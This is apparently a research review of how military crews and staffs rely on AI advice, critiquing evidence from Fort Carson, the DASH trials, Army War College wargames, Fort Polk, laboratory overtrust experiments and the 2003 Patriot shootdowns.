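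Despite substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology. In after-action reviews, they raised concerns about safety and reliability. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the equipment was too new to the soldiers and that they received too little explanation when it failed. However, manual driving is ambiguous evidence of distrust here, because safety rules limited the vehicle's speed in autonomous mode. A crew in a hurry had reason to drive manually even if it trusted the autonomy.

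The low ratings may also have been justified, since the vehicles were prototypes with technical faults. Brewer and colleagues do not compare the ratings with a record of how often the vehicles failed, so we don't know whether the soldiers' trust matched the vehicles' reliability.

Good gunnery scores alongside low trust seem to conflict with other research. In *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) simulated an autonomous teammate in a drone crew and found that low-performing teams trusted it less than medium- and high-performing teams did. The results may differ because crews at Fort Carson could score well by doing the work themselves. The published trust ratings are averages for each role across all crews, so they don't show whether Crew 7 trusted its vehicle less than other crews trusted theirs.

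### Did opinions spread within the crews?

The gunners criticised the vehicle's autonomous driving, although they had not used it to control the vehicle. They rated its autonomous capability at 2.00 on average, close to the operators' 1.43. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. This is plausible, since a gunner who hears an operator complain learns about the driving system indirectly. But the gunners may also have watched the vehicle drive badly, or heard the same complaints from the rest of the platoon.

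To separate these explanations, researchers could question operators and gunners individually before the first run, after it, and after the crew's review. They could also ask whether each opinion comes from using the system, watching it or hearing about it. If opinions spread within crews, gunners' opinions should move closer to those of their own operator than to those of other crews' operators.

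Four crews are barely enough to establish this. Four gunners can be paired with four operators in 24 ways, so even if the real pairs matched better than any other arrangement, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent. With four crews, a correlation between crews' trust and their gunnery scores would have to reach 0.95 to be significant. All four crews came from the same platoon and used the same prototypes, so another unit with a more reliable vehicle might behave quite differently.

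### What crews' conversations can show

Brewer and colleagues also transcribed four gunnery runs and used software to count the kinds of words crews used. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", usually made up 6 to 8 per cent of the conversation, against about 2.7 per cent in ordinary language. In the lowest-scoring run, they made up about 4 per cent. Brewer and colleagues suggest that such words may indicate how well a crew is working, and perhaps how much its members trust one another.

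This is a weak basis for a measure of trust. If word counts and scores were unrelated, the lowest-scoring of four runs would still have the fewest perception words one time in four. Poor performance could also cause the low word count, because a crew that finds few targets has less to say about seeing them.

A crew's structure can make some methods of analysis useless. In a study by Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020, *Human–Autonomy Teaming*), 12 pairs of West Point cadets completed gunnery exercises with a simulated robotic vehicle. A retired Army master gunner on the research team played their commander and did most of the talking. Researchers often study who speaks to whom, or whether teammates start to use similar language, but here those methods would mainly have described the commander's instructions. Schaefer and colleagues instead used the recordings to measure when each crew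 noticed a target, fired and first hit it. These times measure how well a crew works together, but not whether it trusts the machine, because a crew that ignores the machine can also be fast.

### Who checks the machine in a headquarters

In a headquarters, a machine's plan passes through several sections that each know part of the subject. This should make errors easier to catch, but only if someone checks each part. In the first staff, three independent reviewers let through 12.5 per cent of bad plans. If two of them approve every plan because they assume the third has checked it, the figure rises to 50 per cent, the same as with one reviewer.

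Researchers can look for such gaps by listing the parts of an order that came from the program and questioning each officer separately after the order goes out. They ask which parts the officer checked, against what source, and who the officer thinks checked the rest. They then compare the answers with message logs and records of opened files. The results for an order to cross a river might look like this.

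| Part of the plan | Section most officers think checked it | Section that reports checking it | Evidence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load limit of the northern bridge | Engineers (10 of 12 officers) | None | Nobody opened the engineers' report |
| Position of the enemy's guns | Intelligence (12 of 12) | Intelligence | Intelligence opened only the program's summary |
| Fuel for the crossing | Logistics (11 of 12) | Logistics | Logistics opened the fuel table and corrected a figure |

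Nobody checked the load limit, although ten officers believed that the engineers had. The intelligence section checked the position of the guns, but against a summary that would repeat any mistake the program had made. Only the fuel estimate was checked independently. All twelve officers could have given the program a moderate trust rating on a questionnaire without revealing either problem.

Message logs omit much of what happens in a headquarters, where officers also raise doubts aloud. Automatic transcription could help, but the Army researchers found the software they tested too inaccurate for reliable analysis of what people said. The questions can also change behaviour. An officer who has to answer "Who checked the bridge?" in the middle of planning may go and check it, so researchers should wait to ask until the order is finished. If they repeat the exercise, they should expect the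 staff to be more careful the second time.

A planted error makes the map more informative because researchers can follow it from section to section. They record who saw the false load limit, who doubted it, whom they told, and whether the doubt reached someone with authority to change the order. If a lieutenant notices the error but says nothing, the headquarters has still missed it, so counting individual detections would make the headquarters look safer than it is.

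### The Army War College wargames

Published evidence on how whole staffs rely on AI is mostly anecdotal. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame held on 18 July 2025 during a course for staff officers at the Army War College. One team had access to Scale AI's Donovan system, which ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at first, and the team consulted it as soon as the organisers allowed it.

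Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The team adopted it and realised only after thirty minutes of play that the plan was flawed. Even then, one member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the recommendation anchored the team's thinking, delayed necessary changes and nearly caused the team to lose the game.

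The remark is good evidence that one officer deferred to the machine, but weaker evidence about the team. Other members had recognised the flaw, and the article does not report how many agreed with the remark or how long it delayed them. It also gives no result for a team without AI, which might have overlooked the same limits. A log of when each member first doubted the plan, and what happened when they spoke up, would show whether the team was slow to notice the problem or slow to act on it.

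Wilcox and Metcalf's other example is the exercise in which Army strategists were developing a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack and neither they nor the AI considered Taiwan. The article presents this as the AI failing to broaden their thinking. However, the lead facilitator commented that students had been leaving Taiwan out ever since it became less prominent in the news, so the AI may not have caused the omission. The strategists also ended with a far less aggressive policy than the AI had first recommended, which suggests that its opening advice did not anchor them on that point.

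Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and experiential. The War College is expanding its use of generative AI in wargames to explore these findings further. The two games are useful for deciding what to measure, but they cannot show how often staffs defer to AI.

### Why four headquarters are only four cases

People in the same headquarters share a commander, procedures and rumours about the software, so their answers about trust are not independent. If a study surveys 30 people in each of four headquarters, and answers within a headquarters correlate at 0.2, the formula used for repeated planted errors multiplies the variance of the estimated average by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2, or 6.8. The 120 participants then provide about as much information about average trust as 18 independent ones.

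A study of four headquarters has a sample size of four for any claim about headquarters themselves, even if it questions 300 people in each. Suppose researchers want to know whether naming one officer to check the program's output helps a headquarters catch more errors. They assign such an officer in two of the four headquarters, chosen at random, and both catch more errors than the other two. There are six ways to choose two headquarters out of four, so this result would occur by chance one time in six even if the officer made no difference. With eight headquarters, four in each group, the probability that all four with an officer would catch more errors than the other four by chance would be 1 in 70.

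The Army Research Laboratory's simulator study shows how easily researchers can overstate their sample size. Crowell and colleagues used data from seven soldiers to test whether crew members' pupil sizes were more closely synchronized when the soldiers rated their team as more cohesive. Across 16 missions, the correlation was 0.38 and not significant (p = .14). The researchers then counted every pair of soldiers in every mission separately, which produced 203 observations. The correlation was weaker, at 0.23, but became statistically significant (p = .001).

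Seven soldiers can form only 21 different pairs, and each soldier belongs to six of them, so the 203 observations are far from independent.

Researchers can learn more from a few headquarters by testing each one both with and without the named checker, and varying which comes first because staffs improve with practice. If the checker had no effect, the probability that every headquarters in a study of four would catch more errors with it is 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. With five headquarters, the probability falls to about 3 per cent.

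## Observing AI use in military exercises

In an exercise, a whole staff works for days on a problem that changes in response to its actions, so researchers can see who uses an AI system, who disputes its output and what reaches the final order. They usually can't interrupt to ask questions, and they may not control which mistakes the AI makes. They reconstruct events from observers in the room, the software's logs and the after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened and why. At Fort Carson, for example, Army researchers transcribed crews' conversations and attended their after-action reviews.

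### Embedded observers

An embedded observer sits with the staff and records what they do with the AI's advice. Observers use a coding scheme, a list of defined behaviours, so that their notes are comparable. Hartzler sorted drone operators' behaviour into types such as verification and rejection. A scheme for a headquarters might add asking a colleague, editing the advice and passing it on unread. The definitions have to cover ambiguous cases in advance. For example, opening the engineers' report might count as verification, while rereading the AI's own summary would not.

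Two observers of the same shift should produce nearly the same record, but simple percentage agreement is misleading because most minutes contain nothing to record. Suppose that during an eight-hour shift, observer A notes a check in 40 minutes and observer B in 35, with 30 minutes in common. They agree on 465 of the 480 minutes, or 97 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.78. Yet they agree on only two thirds of the 45 minutes in which at least one of them noted a check.

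The same figures give a rough estimate of how many checks both observers missed. B noted 30 of A's 40 checks, or 75 per cent. If B's 35 checks are also 75 per cent of the total, there were about 47, two more than the 45 the observers noted between them. This assumes that each observer misses checks independently of the other. In practice, both will tend to miss the less noticeable ones, such as a glance at a wall map, so the true number is probably higher.

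Officers may check the AI's recommendations more often because an observer is sitting beside them. Researchers can estimate this effect by sending observers to randomly chosen shifts and comparing the logs with those from unobserved shifts. If officers open a source document for 60 per cent of recommendations on observed shifts and 40 per cent on the others, the observers probably account for much of the difference. Observers should not know which recommendations are wrong, because an observer who expects a wrong one may mistake an ordinary pause for doubt.

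### System logs

The software can record each query, each recommendation and when it appeared, and whether anyone accepted or changed the recommendation. Unlike an observer, a log covers every screen at once and is unaffected by fatigue overnight.

Logs do not record what people say to one another. If a captain reads a recommendation on a colleague's screen, objects aloud and persuades the colleague to drop it, the log will show only that nobody accepted the recommendation. It will look the same if an officer read the advice and thought it foolish, or never looked at it. Under-reliance is therefore hard to measure from logs alone.

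Records of accepted recommendations can be ambiguous. Some officers may press "accept" just to clear a message from the screen, and others may copy a recommendation onto a paper map without pressing anything. If several people share a login, researchers can't tell who did what. Test teams should try the software with a few users before the exercise to find out what each button means to them.

### After-action reviews

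Reviews can supply the reasons for people's actions that logs and observers miss. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a DARPA test in which a pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Researchers would have to learn that reason from the pilot, since a log would show only when he turned the assistant off.

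In reviews, people give their reasons after they know how the exercise ended. An officer whose convoy drove into an ambush may sincerely remember having doubted the route. Rank affects reviews as it does questionnaires. A lieutenant who has just heard the colonel praise the program may not mention that the program lost track of a battalion.

Researchers can reduce both problems by asking each officer to write a short account before the group meets and, if possible, before anyone announces the result. The facilitator can then let the most junior person speak first. Replaying a recording of the screen helps officers remember what they saw, although it may prompt them to invent a sensible reason for something they did without thinking.

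### One recommendation from screen to order

Researchers combine the sources by putting every entry on one timeline. In an invented example, a planning program recommends placing a battery of guns on Hill 40 to support a river crossing. The hill is 31 kilometres from the target and the guns have a range of only 24 kilometres, so the recommendation is wrong.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
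| 02:10 | Log | The recommendation appears on the major's screen |
| 02:11 | Log | The major opens the range table for six seconds |
| 02:12 | Observer | A captain says the hill is too far away, and the major replies that the program has already checked the range |
| 02:14 | Log | The major accepts the recommendation |
| 02:31 | Published order | The guns go to Hill 40 |
| 08:30 | Captain's written account | "I raised the range but the major was happy with it" |
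| 09:00 | After-action review | The major says the staff knowingly took a risk to save time, and the captain says nothing |

The observer's note suggests that the major deferred to the program after a colleague had found the error. The log alone gives the impression that the major checked the advice before accepting it, and the review that the staff made a deliberate choice. The staff's problem was that a correct objection didn't change the order, so a display that made the range easier to see might not have helped.

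This interpretation assumes that the observer's watch and the software's clock agree. If the watch were three minutes fast, the observer would have written 02:15, and the captain's objection would seem to have come after the major's decision. Observers can prevent this error by pressing a key in the software at the start and end of each shift, which gives researchers a common reference point for aligning the two records.

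The timeline alone would show how the advice moved through the staff, but researchers also need the ground truth, here the range of the guns, to tell whether accepting the advice was over-reliance.

### How the DASH trials work

The US Air Force has run one of the most public series of exercises on AI advice, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week trial in Las Vegas, companies and a military software team build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each of the three trials in 2025 covered one kind of decision: which actions are possible and permissible against a target or other object (April), which weapon to use (July), and complete courses of action (September).

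The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to the first trial, listed what the organisers wanted to learn: how many decision opportunities the human-machine team recognised or missed, how fast and accurate its decisions were, how confident the operator was in the solution, and what technical features the software needed. The Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) repeated these questions for the second trial, and a notice on the tender site BidNet Direct did so for the third.

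These questions don't quite measure appropriate reliance. An accuracy score does not show whether a crew's mistakes came from accepting bad recommendations or from replacing good ones. Similarly, an average confidence rating of 6 out of 7 is reassuring only if operators are less confident when the advice is wrong. The organisers could have checked this with data they planned to collect, by matching each confidence rating to the correctness of the solution.

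Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes DASH 1, in which American and Canadian personnel worked through a scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. Colonel Christopher Cannon, the officer in charge, gave the initial results in SIGNAL Media's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. The human-machine team's average decision time was a seventh of the time taken without AI. The software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

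Only the first of these results describes people working with the software, while the others describe its output. Some of the gain in speed may also come from practice, since the AI run always came second. Developers wrote the tools between the two runs, so the organisers could not have had half the crews start with AI. But they could have asked another crew to do both scenarios without AI, to measure how much people speed up from practice alone.

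### Speed and subtle errors in DASH 2

The Department of War's official account of the second trial, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working without them. In one hour, two of the vendors' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems.

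Published estimates of the gain in speed vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that leads the series, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, said that the AI generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people generated three in about 16 minutes. That makes the AI 120 times faster at producing a set of options, or 400 times faster per option, which is the figure given in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

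General Claude's figures measure how long it takes to produce options, but an operator still has to choose one. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, but the operators had about three minutes per problem, so they must have relied on the software's ranking. An overall acceptance rate would mean little, because 20 choices out of 6,000 is 0.3 per cent even if operators always took the first option. A useful log would record which options appeared on the screen, in what order, and which were wrong.

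Official statements and press reports also differ in tone about errors. The Department of War said the software's accuracy was on par with human performance, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of one tool's recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. General Claude told reporters that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone, he gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

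Both descriptions can be true. If people and software each get 30 per cent of their options wrong, a team that writes three options produces about one bad option, while software that writes 90 produces 27. Operators therefore have many more of the software's errors to catch, even though the error rate is the same. Breaking Defense also points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

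The operators did not always have that expertise. The scenario included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and space systems, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He also valued the tool for suggesting options he would not have considered. Operators are least able to check such suggestions, so a study of reliance should score them separately from suggestions within the operator's own field.

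Official statements about DASH 2 give no figure for how often operators accepted an unsuitable weapon. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teaming, which might show how often this happened. Those data would need careful analysis because vendors often sat beside the operators, and some ran the simulation themselves while airmen instructed them. A vendor's actions could be logged as a battle manager's, and an operator may be reluctant to reject a tool in front of the person who wrote it.

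### What the 97 and 48 per cent in DASH 3 compare

The best-known result of the series comes from the third trial. Ohlund reported in the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the AI systems took less than one.

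This compares the best machine with typical humans. Seven teams built tools, and choosing the best one after seeing the results favours the machines. If all seven tools produced viable options 80 per cent of the time, and evaluators graded 30 options from each, the highest of the seven scores would average about 90 per cent through luck alone. That much luck could not explain a gap of 49 points, but a buyer would also want to know how the median tool did. A comparison with the best human crew would be informative too.

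In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained several other differences. The organisers deliberately gave operators unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and one hour to solve them. Some participants were junior, including an enlisted airman with two years' training. The operators worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the best tool was the one whose vendor had standardised the data beforehand. The result therefore compares software using well-prepared data with people working under pressure outside their specialty.

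Henley does not say who judged viability or whether they knew which options came from a machine. The standard they used also matters. The briefing included tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. If the judges mainly checked plans against those tables, software that retained every figure would score well, while a crew that misremembered one would lose marks for an otherwise sensible plan. Ohlund said that "the computer does not forget" and attributed part of the difference to memory.

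The account also does not give the number of operators or the number of options that the judges rated. If 48 per cent meant 12 options out of 25, the margin of error would be at least 20 percentage points, and wider if several options came from the same crew. The machine would probably still have an advantage, but it might be considerably larger or smaller than reported.

The trial is also only weak evidence that the developers had fixed the kind of error General Claude described. Because of limits in the simulation, organisers introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output, but a plan that invents nothing can still fail because it overlooks cloud.

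The most important gap for research on reliance is that both percentages describe options before anyone decided whether to use them. If crews working with the 97 per cent tool had submitted final plans that were 99 per cent viable, they would have removed some of its errors, whereas a figure of 90 per cent would mean they had made its output worse. The public account does not report how many final plans were viable or how often operators accepted bad options. The weaker tools would be more useful for measuring how often operators accept bad options, because the winner produced only about three per 100.

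Henley also reports that operators were sceptical at first and that their trust steadily increased. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust. Her statement suggests she treated the outputs as drafts, which is sensible. But it is one quotation chosen for an official article, and participants may have felt pressure to report success. The observers' notes would show whether she corrected the remaining 20 per cent.

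### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three kinds of decision in a larger trial called MASH. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes how airmen and Space Force personnel acted as both operators and expert evaluators. They looked for limitations in the tools and reported what they found to developers sitting directly behind them.

This arrangement could produce a detailed record of which faults people notice, because operators voice their objections as they work. The record would probably overstate how many faults they notice in normal use, since the organisers had asked them to look. The arrangement also makes operators poor judges of the final result, because by the second week they had helped to shape the tools they were evaluating. One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could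 now complete five or six, though the week's practice may explain some of that improvement. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled those in the previous trials (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

Another DASH followed in July 2026. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) describes the exercise's subject as posturing and sustaining assets, with tools that find gaps, weigh trade-offs and assess countermoves. The laboratory's "orchestrator" software connected the competing tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that another program measured how each run went, with and without the vendors' tools, and immediately showed the results to operators and vendors.

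Shared software of this kind makes it easier to log every tool the same way. Immediate feedback helps developers, but it can change how operators behave. A crew that sees its decision time after every run may start accepting recommendations faster to improve that time. Henley gives no results for accuracy or for how often operators accepted bad advice.

The July scenario also changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working, which would make a good test of reliance. If the new rules forbid strikes near a port and a tool still recommends one, everyone can agree that the recommendation is wrong, and researchers can tell from the log when it became wrong. Without having to write a false recommendation themselves, researchers could count how many crews reject it.

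### A brigade's account from Fort Polk

A staff can also document its own use of AI. Three captains from the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division did so for the Modern War Institute at West Point after an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their staff used AI tools to help produce three complete brigade orders, each in about 23 hours.

In one case, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while other officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. Other tools extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order and drafted timelines. The brigade's executive officer had a tool write hard questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke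 through half an hour early. The staff developed its courses of action by hand.

The captains also report seeing the AI give units the wrong designations, invert phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate an advance), make up plausible names for control measures, and miscalculate travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. They say section chiefs caught these errors because the chiefs refused to treat AI output as validated.

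Accounts like this are good evidence of what a staff chose to delegate and what kinds of mistakes occurred. Researchers who want to plant realistic errors could start with the captains' list. The account is much weaker evidence that the checking worked, because it can include only the errors somebody found. If the section chiefs caught 12 errors, there may have been 12 or 30. The captains had also introduced the tools to the staff themselves, and one of them is the brigade's innovation officer.

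The 23 hours are also hard to interpret. The captains say this pace significantly exceeds what most brigade staffs achieve, but they give no figures for other brigades. They also note that the orders met the Army's rule that a headquarters should use only a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates. If the brigade had about 70 hours, a third would be roughly 23, and a staff that worked until its deadline would take that long with or without AI. The captains' more interesting claim is that AI gave the commander and staff more time to think. An observer could test it by comparing the time they spent discussing the plan with the time they spent formatting it.

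The dictated order offers an unusual way to find errors that nobody noticed. Researchers can use the recording to check whether the AI correctly wrote down what the planner said, though not whether the plan was good. They could list every difference between the recording and the AI's draft, then see which ones remained in the published order. They would need to listen to the recording itself, because the transcript may also contain mistakes.

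A comparison brigade working on the same scenario without AI would show how long an unaided staff takes to produce orders and how many errors it makes, such as wrong unit names and misjudged travel times. If the brigade with AI published four such errors per order and the other published six, the AI would have been useful even though some of its mistakes got through. If the figures were reversed, the brigade with AI would have saved time but published more errors.

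Studying two brigades would still give researchers only two cases. But the Fort Polk staff wrote three orders in one exercise, so researchers could also ask each brigade to write some of its orders with AI and some without.

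## Do laboratory and exercise results predict behaviour in war?

An officer at Fort Polk who accepted a wrong travel time from an AI tool risked a late convoy and an awkward after-action review, but in war the same mistake could kill people. Officers facing that risk might rely on machines either more or less than they do in training, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

### What war adds

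| Condition | Why it may raise reliance | Why it may lower reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Ignoring a warning could cost an officer the crew | Following a recommendation could kill civilians, so the officer checks it first |
| Fear | Frightened people take in less and may seize the first answer on offer | Frightened people may fall back on drills they learned without the machine |
| Fatigue | Checking takes effort that a tired officer would rather save | A tired officer may miss a prompt or not bother to open the program |
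| Blame | "The system recommended it" is a defence at an inquiry | The officer who signs the order may not want to stake a career on software |
| A deceiving enemy | Decoys make officers doubt their own eyes | Officers who suspect that the enemy is fooling the machine may reject its sound advice too |
| Long exposure | Months without a visible error make checking seem pointless | A unit remembers an error that killed someone |

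Danger can also change what people do with advice without changing how much they trust it. Suppose an air-defence crew wants to keep losses as low as possible. It should fire at an aircraft when:

Probability that it is hostile > cost of hitting a friend ÷ (cost of hitting a friend + cost of sparing an enemy)

If a simulator deducts ten points for either shooting a friend or letting an enemy through, a crew trying to minimise its expected loss should fire when the chance of an enemy exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 50 per cent. In war, a missile that gets through might kill 45 people at an airfield, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill five, so the threshold falls to 5 ÷ (5 + 45), or 10 per cent. If the machine's warning means a 30 per cent chance of an enemy, the same crew should hold fire in the simulator but shoot in war.

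The balance of harm is reversed for a strike on a building that may be a school. If a wrong strike would kill 95 people and a missed target would lead to five deaths, officers should be at least 95 per cent sure that a recommendation to strike is right before they accept it. War could therefore raise reliance on one kind of advice and lower it on another within the same headquarters.

### Experiments that raise or simulate the stakes

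Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to decide on simulated drone strikes with advice from a robot. To make the stakes feel real, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. They saw one of the images again without its mark and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After they answered, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

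When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and their decision about killing 61.9 per cent of the time. Among 423 online participants in the second experiment, the figures were 67.3 and 66.7 per cent. The robot had told everyone that it could make mistakes. In the first experiment, participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, so the robot, which disagreed at random, was usually wrong when it did. After it disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent.

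In the second experiment, accuracy clearly fell, from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, but the size of the drop is puzzling. Reversing 67.3 per cent of answers at random would have left accuracy at about 45 per cent. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones, which should have left it higher than that.

These rates are a poor guide to what a drone crew would do. Participants never learned whether an answer had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and it is sensible to defer to a partner who seems more capable. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

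Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, as the rule about consequences would predict for people who dread killing the innocent. This finding may be more useful for predicting behaviour in war than the overall rate. People may therefore be more likely to follow bad advice to hold fire than bad advice to shoot.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, reports more reassuring results. Participants often questioned the robot adviser's moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. But they were judging moral advice, not a robot's claim about what an image showed. They were also describing their own reasoning, and few people would admit to following a robot blindly.

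A virtual-reality experiment in Berlin simulated danger to the participants themselves. The 65 participants had to cross a ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. They first had to diagnose the atmosphere and choose a coating to protect the ramp, which could otherwise break and let them fall. Some had an aid that only narrowed down the possible diagnoses, while others had one that gave a complete diagnosis, which they could accept without checking.

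Participants with the complete diagnosis checked more of the underlying readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, and took about four seconds longer per trial (42.6 against 38.7). Their reported trust did not differ significantly between the two heights, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change. The aid was always right, so the experiment can't show whether danger helps people catch errors. Participants' sense of danger also faded during the session, which suggests that it would be hard to sustain in a simulation of months of war. The researchers excluded three people as outliers because they had never checked a recommendation, although a commander worried about over-reliance would most want to know about such people.

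Earlier experiments on risk had mixed results. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people relied less on a route-planning aid when the scenario described more road hazards. In a military navigation task, Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that people favoured an automated tool over a human adviser when the risk of attack was high. But the human adviser gave no reasons and contradicted the record of past attacks, so participants may have been rejecting an unsupported opinion.

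Chancey and colleagues (2017) told some participants that poor performance would prolong the session by half an hour. Trust helped to explain how far people complied with the automation in that group, but not among the other participants. If danger has a similar effect, trust questionnaires might predict behaviour better in war than in the laboratory, though a longer session is a very mild threat by comparison.

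Research on financial incentives suggests that high stakes increase caution more than skill. Enke and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, offered some of their 1,236 students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers. These students took 40 per cent longer, but their accuracy on tests of biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant first number pulls an estimate towards it, improved only slightly or not at all. Holt and Laury (2002) found that people choosing between safer and riskier lotteries became more cautious when real prizes were multiplied, but not when imaginary ones were. Officers in war may likewise spend longer checking advice and demand more certainty without getting better at telling good advice from bad. However, these studies did not test the effects of fatigue, fear or the risk of losing a crew.

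### Officers, civilians and wargames

The cadets at West Point accepted wrong AI identifications about half as often as civilians did, so a rate measured in civilians may be a poor estimate for soldiers. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave students and military officers the same counterterrorism problem, found significant differences in their decisions, and warned against using students as substitutes for officers.

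*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) supports a more optimistic conclusion. It pooled 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and the two groups usually responded in similar ways. This is compatible with the other findings, because officers may start from a different level than civilians and still react to a change in the same direction. But the experiments concerned politics, not advice from machines, and comparing officers with civilians in peacetime does not show how either would behave under fire.

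Wargames put the right people in a more realistic role, but a remark often cited as proof that they predict war is weak evidence. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. The college had played that war in so many ways that some game was bound to resemble each event, and Nimitz was describing the course of the war, not the quality of anyone's decisions.

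*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) offers evidence closer to individual choices. In declassified American wargames from the Cold War, senior players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and real leaders in that period did not use them. The match is encouraging, but one shared outcome is weak evidence about routine decisions made hundreds of times a day. Players also know the game will end and nobody will die, so they may be bolder with a new AI tool than they would be in a crisis.

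### Can the direction of an effect carry over when the rate does not?

People who doubt that laboratory results predict behaviour in war can point to almost every difference described so far, including participants who are guessing, penalties measured in points, and error rates far above those of a fielded system. Defenders reply that experiments are meant to identify causes. They argue that if people defer more when they are unsure of themselves, as they did in Holbrook's experiments, drone crews should show the same tendency, even if they reverse 10 per cent of their decisions instead of 67 per cent.

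The defenders are right about many comparisons, but the direction of an effect can also reverse in war. Suppose officers who have two minutes to read written explanations accept 30 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 40 per cent without explanations. In war, officers with ten seconds may see only that an explanation exists and feel reassured, so they could accept more wrong advice than they would without one. An effect is more likely to carry over if the condition that produces it, here time to read, is also present in war.

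Laboratory results can help a designer choose between two displays if the test reproduces the time limits and workload of operations, but they don't justify promising that crews will miss fewer than one error in 100 in combat. That promise depends on the actual rate of missed errors rather than only on which display is better.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

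The British inquiry into the first shootdown found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, using criteria broad enough to fit many kinds of missile. The aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

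In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, likewise found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that the batteries had nine ballistic missile engagements amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With those numbers, a system that mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would produce about ten false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. A crew trained mainly against enemy missiles would have had little reason to expect so many false alarms.

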